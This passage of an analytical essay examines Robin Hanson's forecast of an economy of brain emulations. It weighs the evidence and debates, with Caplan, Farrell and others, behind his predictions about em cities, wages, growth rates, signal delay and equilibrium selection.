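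Defenders of the theory replied in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They complain of inattentive participants, people answering in a non-native language, poor translations, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. They also reanalysed some of the data and ran a new study, and report an effect of distance in time from both. The problems they list can hide a real effect, but inattention alone is an unlikely explanation. If inattentive people show no effect and everyone else shows the original 0.92, more than nine in ten participants must have been inattentive to bring the average down to 0.08.

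Specialists openly disagree about the theory and so have no consensus, which means that by Hanson's own standard a forecaster working today should not derive anything from it. Hanson had better reason to rely on it in 2016, when hundreds of experiments seemed to support it and a large review from the year before had found a medium-sized effect. Dropping the theory would change little in his account of the em economy, because it mainly explains how readers think about the future. But it would weaken the argument that vivid detail helps them think about the future more realistically.

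### Whether a result still holds for ems

A finding can be sound for humans and fail for ems. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in the 1970s. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise. But the pattern depended partly on inflation taking workers and firms by surprise. If a government pushed up prices as a policy, people would come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the pattern would weaken or vanish. More generally, a measured regularity may change when the conditions behind it change.

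An em world changes many conditions at once. Sandberg thinks economists and other social scientists may have little useful to say about it, except where they have found reliable universal rules. He accepts Hanson's claim that the soft sciences have more such rules than outsiders believe, but suspects that these rules may still leave too many possibilities open.

A forecaster can check whether a result applies to ems by identifying the mechanism behind it and asking whether that mechanism would still work under the forecast's premises. Research on pain as a motivator doesn't apply if ems are slaves, because its findings depend on workers being free to quit.

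Often nobody knows the mechanism behind a human pattern well enough to say whether it would carry over to ems. Hanson expects ems to need about a tenth of the workday for breaks, because people do. If fatigue arises in the brain, a faithful emulation will reproduce it. If some of it comes from sore eyes and stiff backs, ems in virtual reality might escape that part, and measurements of people with bodies don't show how large it is. Similarly, emulation would prevent a decline in painters' work caused by failing hands and eyes, but not one caused by running out of ideas.

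It is harder to tell whether findings about innovation apply to ems. Hanson cites research showing that most innovation has come from many small improvements, and expects the same among ems. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan asked why the pattern would not reverse if ems descend from so few humans and the innovators are all alike. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that he had no idea what Caplan was thinking. But Caplan's question makes sense because the answer depends on what produces the small improvements. A million copies of one engineer in a million workplaces will still find them if they come from working on many different practical problems, but will find fewer if they come from different people noticing different things about the same problem. The book says small innovations arise in application and practice, which suggests the first explanation, but Hanson would need evidence that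 the variety of people matters little.

### Working through the prediction of a few huge cities

Checking whether a pattern applies to ems can change a forecast, as Hanson's prediction about cities shows. People today are spread roughly evenly across cities of all sizes. About as many live in cities of one to two million, for example, as in cities of two to four million. Hanson thinks most ems might instead live in a few huge, dense cities, or even one, because virtual meetings would remove much of the congestion that now limits cities but leave the gains from being close together unchanged.

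The book cites a press report on the size of Amazon's data centres as evidence that the gains would stay the same. Baum granted that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but objected that this does not follow from data centres being large. He is right about the source, because the size of Amazon's buildings may be evidence that it pays to keep computers together, but not that an em accountant gains from having em lawyers nearby.

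Hanson was surprised that anybody doubted that ems would cluster. He replied that he had taught urban economics and that economists understand in some detail the forces for and against clustering. He said the main force against it shrinks in an em world and most of the forces for it remain strong, so he called the prediction "quite safe". He didn't say in this reply which forces remain strong, or why. A commenter on Overcoming Bias relayed the same complaint from an economist's Amazon review, that Hanson never shows what benefits clustering would bring to ems.

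Caplan went further. He doubted that "urban concentration" would even mean much in an em world, pointed out that telecommuting had not made cities much larger, and asked whether virtual beings would not lose most of the social reasons for living near others. Hanson's own premise supports this last objection, because ems who can meet without moving avoid traffic but also have less need to live near each other.

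Hanson's answer to Caplan is better than his answer to Baum because he describes mechanisms. Virtual reality would make telecommuting nearly as good as meeting in person, but only at short distances, since fast ems would notice the signal delay across a city. Perhaps 20 percent of ems would do physical work, and all ems would run on hardware that somebody has to supply and maintain.

Some of the gains that economists usually credit to human cities would matter less to ems. A large pool of workers helps a firm find the specialist it needs, but this would matter much less to ems, because the specialist could arrive as data or the firm could order a copy. Shared suppliers would still matter for power, cooling and repairs. People in cities also learn from one another, and how much they learn depends on how easily they can talk. A kilo-em would have to live close by to talk without a lag, but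 an em at human speed could talk comfortably with somebody on another continent. The prediction about cities therefore depends on Hanson's separate prediction that the typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human.

Hanson also expected ems to avoid other problems of city life, because well-designed computers can be safe from theft, assault and disease. Caplan asked why computer viruses would not plague ems as germs plague us. Hanson pointed to technologies such as operating-system cores that engineers can mathematically prove secure. Caplan's worry is fair for em life in general, but it has little to do with the size of cities. Crowding helps germs spread, whereas a computer virus can reach a distant victim over the network almost as easily as a near one.

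Fast ems therefore seem likely to cluster, largely because of signal delay, which hardly affects human cities. The claim that they will gather in only a handful of cities, or just one, is much stronger. Supporting it would require estimates of how quickly the gains from extra neighbours tail off and how quickly costs such as cooling rise, and Hanson gives none in his replies. He still relies on this claim when he predicts that only a few huge nations will matter and when he lists stronger urban concentration among the reasons for faster innovation, so both conclusions are less certain than the claim itself.

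### How theories have performed in new conditions

Nobody can test a theory on ems, but researchers have tested theories on conditions that were new at the time. The economist Daniel McFadden did this with BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's electric railway, while it was under construction. He describes this work in Access Magazine.

Transport planners in 1970 mostly used gravity models. They divided a city into zones and assumed that travel between two zones rose with their size and fell with the time the trip took. These models worked for tracking existing flows but were little help in predicting the use of a kind of transport that did not exist yet. McFadden modelled individual people instead. He treated each way of travelling as a bundle of features, such as cost, waiting time and the walk to the stop, and estimated how people trade one feature against another. This let him treat a new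 railway as a new bundle of familiar features. His team surveyed travellers before BART opened and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. Hanson likewise needs to use mechanisms measured under old conditions to predict outcomes under new ones. But McFadden admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Because the total was right even though some of its parts were wrong, one accurate forecast should not be taken as proof of a theory.

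BART is also a famous success in a field with many failures. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins 2005) reports on a study that included 27 rail projects, whose planners overestimated passenger numbers by 106 percent on average. Nine in ten of those forecasts were too high. Some of the errors may have come from salesmanship rather than bad theory. McFadden detected "a dollop of BART boosterism" in the official figure.

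Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) ran a more systematic test in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They collected data from 14 papers, covering 44 groups of experimental subjects. Each subject had seen lotteries with two possible prizes and reported the guaranteed sum that seemed worth as much as each lottery. The researchers compared two economic theories of how people value risk with two flexible machine-learning methods that start with no theory of behavior.

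When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same group, machine learning was slightly more accurate. Both machine-learning methods beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the better theory, cumulative prospect theory, made errors only 6 percent larger on average than those of a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods. The researchers then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the smallest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score of 1 means that the transferred method predicted as well as the best method fitted to that group. Prospect theory was much less likely to make large errors on a new group: the middle 90 percent of its scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

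Theory helped when the lotteries were new, but made no real difference when only the people were new. Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on just the 30 groups, from different countries, whose subjects had seen nearly the same lotteries. The theories lost most of their advantage, and the raw errors were indistinguishable.

They explain this with a small example. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An economic theory and a crude machine-learning rule can both fit that fact exactly. Now suppose they are offered a lottery that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise, which they value at $11. The fitted theory predicts nearly $11, because it includes a rule connecting people's choices across lotteries. The crude rule was fitted only to the $3 value, so it predicts $3 again. If people instead come to value the original lottery at $4, both methods still predict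 $3 and are equally wrong.

Ems face situations that no human has faced, which is where theory does best, but they might also respond differently from the humans economists have studied. Hanson's premises limit this difference, since an em responds much as its original would. They don't remove it, because employers would copy an unusual few people and might tweak the copies.

Andrews and colleagues can also give a guarantee about the error in a new group, but it doesn't extend to an em world. With 44 groups, the error in a new group should stay below the 95th percentile of past errors with a probability of at least 0.95 × 43/45, or 91 percent, if the new group comes from the same source as the old ones. If it doesn't, they use Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which any given sample could be more or less likely under the new conditions. The guaranteed probability is then 0.95 × 43/(44 + Γ²),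 which is 77 percent when Γ is 3 and 28 percent when Γ is 10. Past samples could not have included an emulation society, so Γ has no upper limit and the guaranteed probability falls to zero. Economic theory might still work there, but we can't infer that from these experiments.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) pairs this result with a 2019 finding on conditional cash transfers (payments to families who meet set conditions) that models with an economic structure led to better advice for new settings than machine learning did. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) compares machine learning with engineering models of ships. The models with fixed engineering constraints generally transferred better. But some models kept the engineering equations and estimated the coefficients from data, and these lost most of the effect of a ship's speed when applied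 to new conditions, just as machine learning did. For the em forecast, this is a reason to trust the direction of an effect more than its size. Copying should lower wages whatever the exact figures, but the claim that many short tasks will last about an hour depends on a fatigue rate measured in humans.

It also matters that ems are copies of people and not just any kind of software, because Hanson's forecast needs them to decide in human ways as well as to face human-style markets. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) fitted simple models of behavior to language models in seven standard economic decision problems. When they changed how a problem was presented but kept its payoffs the same, the fitted models' predictions became substantially worse. This is no evidence against Hanson, since language models are not emulations, but it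 does count against the idea that incentives alone make any mind behave predictably.

The least encouraging evidence comes from social scientists' own forecasts. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked 86 teams to predict twelve American trends, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, month by month for a year from May 2020. Each team received more than three years of past data. The organizers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and of three simple statistical rules, such as extending a straight line. The scientists beat the public on four of the twelve trends and beat all three statistical rules on only one. In a second tournament six months later, with more data, they beat the rules on five. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their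 accuracy.

About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and in the first tournament they predicted no better than the public, while the teams that modelled the data predicted better. Hanson has no em data to model, so he has to rely on theory and intuition, the less accurate approach in that tournament. The pandemic made prediction harder because many of the trends moved unusually in its first six months. The scientists' errors were larger in those months than in the following six, apparently because many had assumed that the latest figures would continue. Having data from the new conditions helped more than having a shorter period to forecast. Teams that had taken part from the start predicted the same later months better six months into the pandemic than they had at its outset.

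Some of the results are encouraging for Hanson. Teams with simpler statistical models did better, as did teams whose members had published research on the subject. The tournament also asked for the exact level of a trend in a particular month, which Hanson rarely tries to predict. An economist who can't say how polarized Americans will be next March may still know what happens to wages when employers can copy workers cheaply. But Hanson also makes many predictions about what ems will believe and how they will feel about one another, and these are much closer to the subjects the scientists predicted so poorly.

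## Deriving predictions about wages, growth and speed

Hanson's predictions about wages, growth and speed are the easiest to rework. They rely on little more than supply and demand, a textbook growth formula and school physics, and a reader who doubts one of his numbers can substitute another.

### Wages

Suppose that contract lawyers earn $40 an hour, and that an em who does the job equally well costs $2 to run for each hour it experiences. The $2 covers hardware, energy and cooling, and Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on hardware as on the other two combined. Because cost rises in proportion to speed, a kilo-em costs $2,000 per hour of clock time but does a thousand hours of work in that hour, so an hour of work costs $2 at any speed.

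Whoever sells the em's labour, whether the em itself or an investor, gains $38 on each hour. A second copy gains nearly as much, so sellers make more copies. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, which pushes pay down. Suppose pay falls by $1 for every thousand copies. At $30, another copy still brings in $28 more than it costs, so copying continues until pay reaches $2, with 38,000 copies at work. If pay fell below $2, owners would lose money and switch some copies off until it recovered.

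Hanson's 1994 essay also uses the example of a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether she has copies, but she agrees to one if it would find its life worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own brain and body, as long as its pay would cover the loan. She keeps agreeing to more copies until pay falls to the lowest level she accepts. Other lawyers can't keep pay up by holding out for more, because her copies fill the jobs. A large share of contract lawyers therefore end up being copies of one person.

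The argument also assumes that hardware is plentiful. If only 10,000 suitable computers existed, pay would stay at $30, but ems would bid against each other for the computers until rent took everything above subsistence. The owners of the hardware would get rich and order more of it.

Pay can stay well above cost if one seller controls all the copies. In the example, that seller does best by stopping at 19,000 copies. Pay is then $21, and the seller gains $19 on each copy, or $361,000 an hour in total. Another thousand copies would lower pay to $20 for every copy and the total gain to $360,000. A competing seller ignores most of the loss from lower pay because it falls on rivals.

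The table shows how pay falls as the number of independent sellers grows, assuming each seller runs the number of copies that earns it the most given how many the others run.

| Independent sellers | Copies at work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | $21.00 |
| 2 | 25,333 | $14.67 |
| 6 | 32,571 | $7.43 |
| 37 | 37,000 | $3.00 |
| 1,000 | 37,962 | $2.04 |

If the sellers compete by undercutting each other's prices instead, two are enough to bring pay down to about $2. Hanson seems to have this kind of competition in mind. He told Gizmodo that pay in any occupation would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus any extra reward needed to bring a second productive em into the market.

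Training costs noticeably raise wages only in small occupations. If training an em costs $200,000 and each copy then works for 2,000 hours, 10,000 copies can cover the cost by each earning an extra cent an hour. If the world needs only ten such workers, each has to earn an extra $10 an hour.

Hanson's own prediction is looser than the arithmetic. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks. In the example, wages fall to that level, $8 or less, when six sellers compete. The 1,000 people scanned could include six competitors in most large occupations, though perhaps not in every specialised one.

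Hanson also concludes that most of the extra pay for talent would vanish, because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as the worst. In a passage of the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson adds that employers who now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Caplan rejects most of the forecast but accepts this part. Thomas Malthus argued that a population that can outgrow the economy drives its own wages down to subsistence. Caplan calls this theory "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but he thinks it works once people can copy minds like software.

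The same passage also assumes that the ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other." Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies might decide centrally how many members to make, to control the price of its labour. In the book he expects clans to handle labour negotiations for their members. If they do, the number of sellers is the number of clans that can do a job, so a million copies of one lawyer count as one seller.

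### Growth when factories can make workers

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a). Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on capital. If a is one third, doubling the machines without adding workers multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a gain of only 26 percent, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains that this is why growth has mostly had to wait for innovations, since nobody can increase the number of skilled workers as fast as the number of machines.

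Factories can make ems as fast as they make machines. Suppose that managers keep b ems for every unit of capital, so that L = bK. Putting this into the formula gives

Y = A·K^a·(bK)^(1−a) = A·b^(1−a)·K.

Everything in front of the last K is constant, so output is now proportional to capital. Doubling both the machines and the ems doubles output, and growth is no longer limited by the time it takes for children to grow up or for someone to have a good idea.

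Such an economy grows at a yearly rate of g = sR − d, where R is the value of goods that a dollar's worth of equipment, including em hardware, produces in a year, s is the share of output that people invest in more equipment, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g. If R is 1.5, s is 60 percent and d is 10 percent, then g is 0.8 and the economy doubles in about ten months.

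In a talk, Hanson went further: "Standard economic theory says the economy could double every month, plausibly." The theory allows this but doesn't predict it. Doubling every month requires a growth rate g of 8.3 per year. With the same rates of saving and wear, each dollar of equipment would have to produce $14 of goods a year, and whether it could depends on engineering.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out a more cautious model, in which doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. He assumed shares of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. Each year, technology improves by 1 percent and the human population grows by 1.5 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 34.7 percent a year with continuous compounding. While only humans can do human work, the growth rate in percent is

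(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3,

which doubles output every 16 years. Once machines can do that work, labour's share moves over to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45.

Output now doubles every 18 months. In this model wages also fall as fast as computer prices do, halving every two years.

The predicted doubling time is sensitive to the shares. If people insist that humans do some jobs, so that human labour keeps a share of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. If all the original shares are a fifth larger, and technology improves more slowly so that growth before machine intelligence stays about the same, the doubling time is under six months. When Hanson let technology improve with experience, small changes in the shares made growth speed up without limit. He called his main figures conservative, but they are still far slower than a doubling every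 month.

Fast minds do not close the gap, and Hanson lists the idea that they would as a myth about growth. A kilo-em runs a thousand times faster than a human but needs about a thousand times the hardware of an em at human speed, so an investor gets roughly the same work from one kilo-em as from a thousand human-speed ems.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

Hanson bases his first estimate for the book on factories. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, he reports that machine shops and factories today take one to three months to make a mass of machines similar to the ones they contain. Decades earlier, engineers had also sketched systems that might copy themselves almost completely in six to twelve months.

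In another passage, which Caplan quoted on Bet On It, Hanson considers 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took as long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months, and that innovation could shorten this.

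These examples leave out many inputs. A machine shop buys steel, motors, chips and electricity from other firms, and all of those firms have to double as well. A printer needs plastic and somebody to assemble the printer. Even a very fast machine shop cannot make the economy grow faster than the mines and power stations that supply it.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 calculation about robots and AI, addresses this with American data on what 398 industries buy from one another. The calculation also applies to ems, who would need the same steel and concrete. The author assumed that machines do all human work, that technology otherwise does not change, and that the economy has already shifted towards the industries that help it copy itself, such as construction and machinery. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months. Each row adds a difficulty to those in the rows above.

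| What the calculation includes | Plants run day and night with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 | 15 |

The cost of the workers hardly matters. A $30,000 robot pays for itself in about six weeks and the computers do so in about one week, so the main limit is how fast heavy industry can build more of itself. This supports Hanson's basic argument that growth would speed up enormously if factories could make workers. But even with free labour and plants that run nonstop, the economy takes six months to double. *The Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. A doubling time of one month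 would therefore require manufacturing to become many times faster as well as automatic.

### What earlier eras suggest

Hanson's other estimate comes from history. He divides the human past into three eras. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the foraging era, every 1,000 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. The move to farming made growth 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it about 67 times faster. If the next change were as large as one of these, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to about three weeks (15/250 of a year) or almost three months (15/67 of a year).

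The book and Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, both give a shorter range, from one week to one month. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes from the article, Hanson starts with a doubling time of 15 years, speeds up growth by 60 to 250 times, and arrives at "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months.

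The most likely explanation comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years, and in the fit he preferred, the slow transition from farming to industry reaches its midpoint only in 2020. On this account, twentieth-century growth still mixed the farming and industrial eras, and pure industrial growth would double output every 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives nine days and 38 days, or roughly a week to a month.

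| | Rounded figures | Hanson's preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers' doubling time | 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farmers' doubling time | 1,000 years | 909 years |
| Industry's doubling time | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Speed-up from foraging to farming | 250 times | 246 times |
| Speed-up from farming to industry | 67 times | 144 times |
| Doubling time of the next era | 3 to 12 weeks | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

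The shorter range therefore depends on an industrial growth rate that the world has never reached. In the mid-2020s the world economy was growing by around 3 percent a year, a rate at which it takes more than twenty years to double, and it showed little sign of the acceleration that the fit implies.

The choice of curve matters even more. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves, which gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. This sum fits the data almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. It puts the next doubling time at 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past change repeats. When he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the sum implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model implied 22-fold. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cites his 1998 projection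 from historical trends, which gives a median doubling time of one to two years.

Two or three earlier transitions therefore give a range from about nine days to four years. Hanson calls the pattern "only a weak clue" and chooses one month for the rest of the book. That is near the fast end of the range, and he uses it in several later predictions.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

Caplan called the growth estimate Hanson's "single craziest claim". In his review on Bet On It, he listed zoning, regulation, scarce natural resources, a shortage of good locations, and Murphy's law as things that could slow an em economy. He added that if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He expected even the most favourable country to have plenty of these obstacles, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. On Econlib, he wrote that the world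 economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI.

Caplan also objected to how Hanson handled probability. He argued that a claim this fantastic should start with a probability near zero, because almost all fantastic claims are false, and that two flimsy arguments cannot raise it much.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that somebody could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, he said, but people eventually overcame them, and the book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He asked whether Caplan really thought nobody would ever remove the obstacles, even if doing so might let a city or nation quickly dominate the world. He suspected that Caplan would have given manned flight a very low probability in 1850. Later, summing up the debate on the blog, he added that growth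 rates had twice jumped more than fifty-fold, each time within less than one doubling time of the old economy.

Hanson did not persuade Caplan, who replied that people had already flown by 1850 and that predicting an invention is very different from predicting that it will quickly transform society. Caplan could believe in a 1 percent chance of ems within a century, but he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that world output would double every month if they arrived. He argued that an economy that keeps doubling meets "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and that Hanson was mechanically applying growth theory to a situation it wasn't designed for. He predicted that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

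Factory construction illustrates Caplan's accelerating bottlenecks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats about six months as the current best time for building a large plant, such as the Tesla factory in Shanghai that went up in 168 days. An economy doubling every month would grow about 45-fold in that time, so a plant would be far too small for its market when it opened. Hanson expects builders to assemble em cities quickly from modular units, but they would have to cut construction from months to days, and every other slow process would need a similar speedup.

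Energy limits how long such growth could last. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would match all of that sunlight after about 13 months. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so this limit is less of a problem for him than it seems. A reader of his first reply to Caplan started from the tonnage of today's cement industry, doubled it every month, and calculated that ems could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years. The reader was not put off by this result.

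Caplan's own prediction, that growth would not even double, looks too low. It implies that world growth would stay below about 6 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, with single years of around 15 percent, even with plenty of regulation and only human workers. The review also concludes that limits on land and energy would still allow explosive growth, about 30 percent a year, if full automation arrived within 20 years. In the table above, the economy doubles about every two years even after allowing for worse mines, slow construction and ordinary consumption.

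Those calculations don't include politics, which Caplan named first. They may also miss a bottleneck within a broad industry. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought advanced computer chips were a plausible limit because their industry is very complex and slow to expand. The author replied that chips need only a small share of all physical capital, but admitted that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector in the data.

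The strength of a bottleneck also depends on how easily producers can work around it. In Hanson's cautious model, only humans can do some jobs, and growth slows only moderately. But this result assumes that producers can partly make up for scarce human labour by using more of everything else. If every product needed a fixed amount of human work, output could grow no faster than the supply of that work, however many ems there were.

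Hanson is right that growth would probably become much faster than anything on record. His evidence supports a doubling time of around a year much better than one of a month. Caplan's odds of one in a million are also hard to defend, because nobody has observed enough economies gaining a cheap substitute for human labour to justify such extreme odds.

### Speed, distance and body size

The 15-kilometre limit on meetings between kilo-ems comes from setting a signal's round-trip time equal to a human reaction time, about 0.1 seconds. Light travels 300,000 kilometres per second, so a 30-kilometre round trip takes 0.1 milliseconds, which a kilo-em experiences as 0.1 seconds.

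For an em running at any speed, the greatest comfortable distance is

300,000 km/s × 0.1 s / (2 × speed) = 15,000 km / speed,

where a speed of 1 is human speed. An em at human speed can meet somebody 15,000 kilometres away, and one at a million times human speed has to stay within 15 metres.

The result changes little under reasonable corrections. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, which reduces the distance for a kilo-em to 10 kilometres, and switching equipment reduces it further. But people usually take closer to 0.2 seconds to react to something they see, and using that figure would double the distance. Better technology could not remove the limit, because no signal can travel faster than light.

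Body size follows from a similar argument. The time a limb takes to swing is roughly its length divided by its speed. Its top speed depends on how much energy each gram of muscle or motor can deliver, which varies little with body size. A limb a thousandth as long therefore swings in about a thousandth of the time. To a kilo-em in a full-sized robot, a half-second step would seem to take more than eight minutes. To feel natural, its body has to be a thousand times shorter, which means 1.7 millimetres tall instead of 1.7 metres. Hanson's 1994 figure fits the same rule, since 1.8 metres divided by 260 is about 7 millimetres.

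Hanson notes that gravity would still seem weaker, and winds stronger, to an em in such a body. An object takes about 0.59 seconds to fall 1.7 metres, but about 0.019 seconds to fall 1.7 millimetres. A kilo-em would experience the shorter fall as 19 seconds, so something dropped from its head height would seem to drift down.

The calculation gives the size of body that is comfortable to control, but doesn't show whether a brain would fit inside. A body a thousand times shorter has a billionth of the volume. The brain fit in the 1994 body because Hanson assumed nanomechanical computers that nobody has built. He also suggested keeping the brain elsewhere and operating the body remotely, in which case signal delay limits how far apart they can be.

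Hanson expects ems to typically choose to run at about a thousand times human speed, partly because slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. This prediction therefore depends on his estimate of economic growth, since the physics above doesn't determine which speed ems will choose.

### How much each result depends on human psychology

The predictions about signal delay and body size depend least on human psychology. Their only psychological input is a reaction time, which experimenters can measure. An em that reacted twice as fast would have to stay within half the distance.

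Growth depends on psychology somewhat more. Ems' moods don't affect how fast factories copy themselves, but somebody has to choose to invest the output instead of consuming it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, ordinary consumption nearly doubles the doubling time. Voters who dislike rapid building could slow growth further.

The wage prediction depends most on how people and clans behave. At least one capable person per clan has to accept being copied for low pay, and the clans that can do a job have to compete instead of banding together. Even so, the prediction that wages will fall close to the cost of running an emulation is more secure than the prediction that the economy will double every month, because Hanson's growth figure depends on how fast future factories can build other factories, which nobody has measured.

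## Looking for other stable outcomes under the same premises

In the contract-lawyer example, pay can settle at only one level once many sellers compete. Many other questions about em society have several possible answers, because whether a practice benefits those who adopt it depends on how many others do the same. When the premises allow more than one equilibrium, a forecaster needs a reason beyond those premises to choose between them.

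### A game with two equilibria

Suppose two em clans regularly divide computer time between them, and each must prepare for either an auction or haggling. The table shows made-up dollar amounts for one clan's gain from a deal. The other clan's gains follow the same pattern.

| | The other clan auctions | The other clan haggles |
|---|---|---|
| Your clan auctions | 10 | 0 |
| Your clan haggles | 6 | 7 |

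Each clan earns more by using the same practice as the other, so it is an equilibrium for both to auction and also for both to haggle. Economists call auctioning payoff-dominant because both clans earn more when they both auction than when they both haggle. Haggling is risk-dominant because a clan loses 7 by abandoning it while the other clan continues, but only 4 by abandoning auctions in the same way.

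Suppose a clan deals with many partners, and a share x of them use auctions. Auctioning earns the clan 10x on average, and haggling earns 6x + 7(1 − x), or 7 − x. The two are equal when x is 7/11, so auctioning earns more only if at least 64 percent of partners already use auctions.

If clans in a large population mostly do whatever pays best at the moment but occasionally experiment, in the long run they spend nearly all their time haggling, although everyone would earn more from auctions. When all of them haggle, about 64 percent would have to try auctions at around the same time before auctions paid better. When all of them use auctions, only about 36 percent would have to switch to haggling before it paid better, which is far more likely to happen by accident.

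*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) shows that this established result depends on attitudes to risk. It replaces the average payoff with (1/β) log E[e^(βR)], where R is the uncertain payoff and E is the average. This gives extra weight to good outcomes when β is positive and to bad ones when β is negative. In the example, a β of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 64 to 43 percent, so auctions win, while a β of −0.2 raises it to 82 percent.

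*Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) models players who can switch strategies as a group, and they settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists. For example, two haggling clans that agree to switch each raise their payoff from 7 to 10. The same payoffs can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, depending on how cautious the players are and whether they can act jointly.

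### Efficiency as the rule for choosing

Hanson usually reasons that stronger competition favours more efficient practices. He expects the em economy to be better at "replacing low-efficiency items and arrangements with higher-efficiency versions". Caplan, who accepts little else in the forecast, quoted this passage in *Hanson's Predictions* and called the claim reasonable. He also agreed that copying productive teams whole would help good firms displace bad ones.

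Hanson's best reason to trust the rule is that whole teams can be copied. Copying a team of twenty that has learned to work well together also copies its habits, so nobody has to persuade 64 percent of a population to change. But this works only for practices inside the team. A copied team that prefers auctions gains nothing from them if all its trading partners haggle.

Hanson doesn't expect perfect efficiency. His chapter summaries list cities that are not dense enough, ems that run too fast, and excessive negotiation costs among the likely failures of em markets. The rule therefore predicts only the direction of change, and he needs a separate argument wherever he assumes ems will reach the efficient outcome.

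### Farrell's objection and Hanson's reply

The political scientist Henry Farrell enjoyed the book but doubted the rule. He thought Hanson relied on the ideas that evolution applies to societies and that it quickly converges on globally efficient outcomes. He said economists often combine these ideas, but he found the combination implausible. Firms in real markets do converge somewhat, for example in how they organise themselves. Farrell thinks politics and homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, plausibly explain this at least as well as the discovery of efficient solutions. Evolution may still find new equilibria, but haltingly and in unexpected ways.

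Farrell drew loosely on Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on knowledge that people do not have yet. He relied more on the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who thought we could identify the factors that generate a society's range of options "even if specific prediction continues to elude us". On this view, social scientists can work out which em worlds are possible, but not which one will come about. Farrell concluded that Hanson was doing much the same job as a good science fiction writer, and said this was why he found the book valuable.

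Farrell offered the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi as a rival world, in which emulated minds called gogols fill the solar system. The techniques that produce gogols can also reshape and break them, and their owners have built "vast and distributed hierarchies of exploitation". Hierarchy comes before markets in this future, unlike in Hanson's. Farrell thought the novels' plots hardly distorted the setting, because they are mostly heists with only a loose connection to the society around them.

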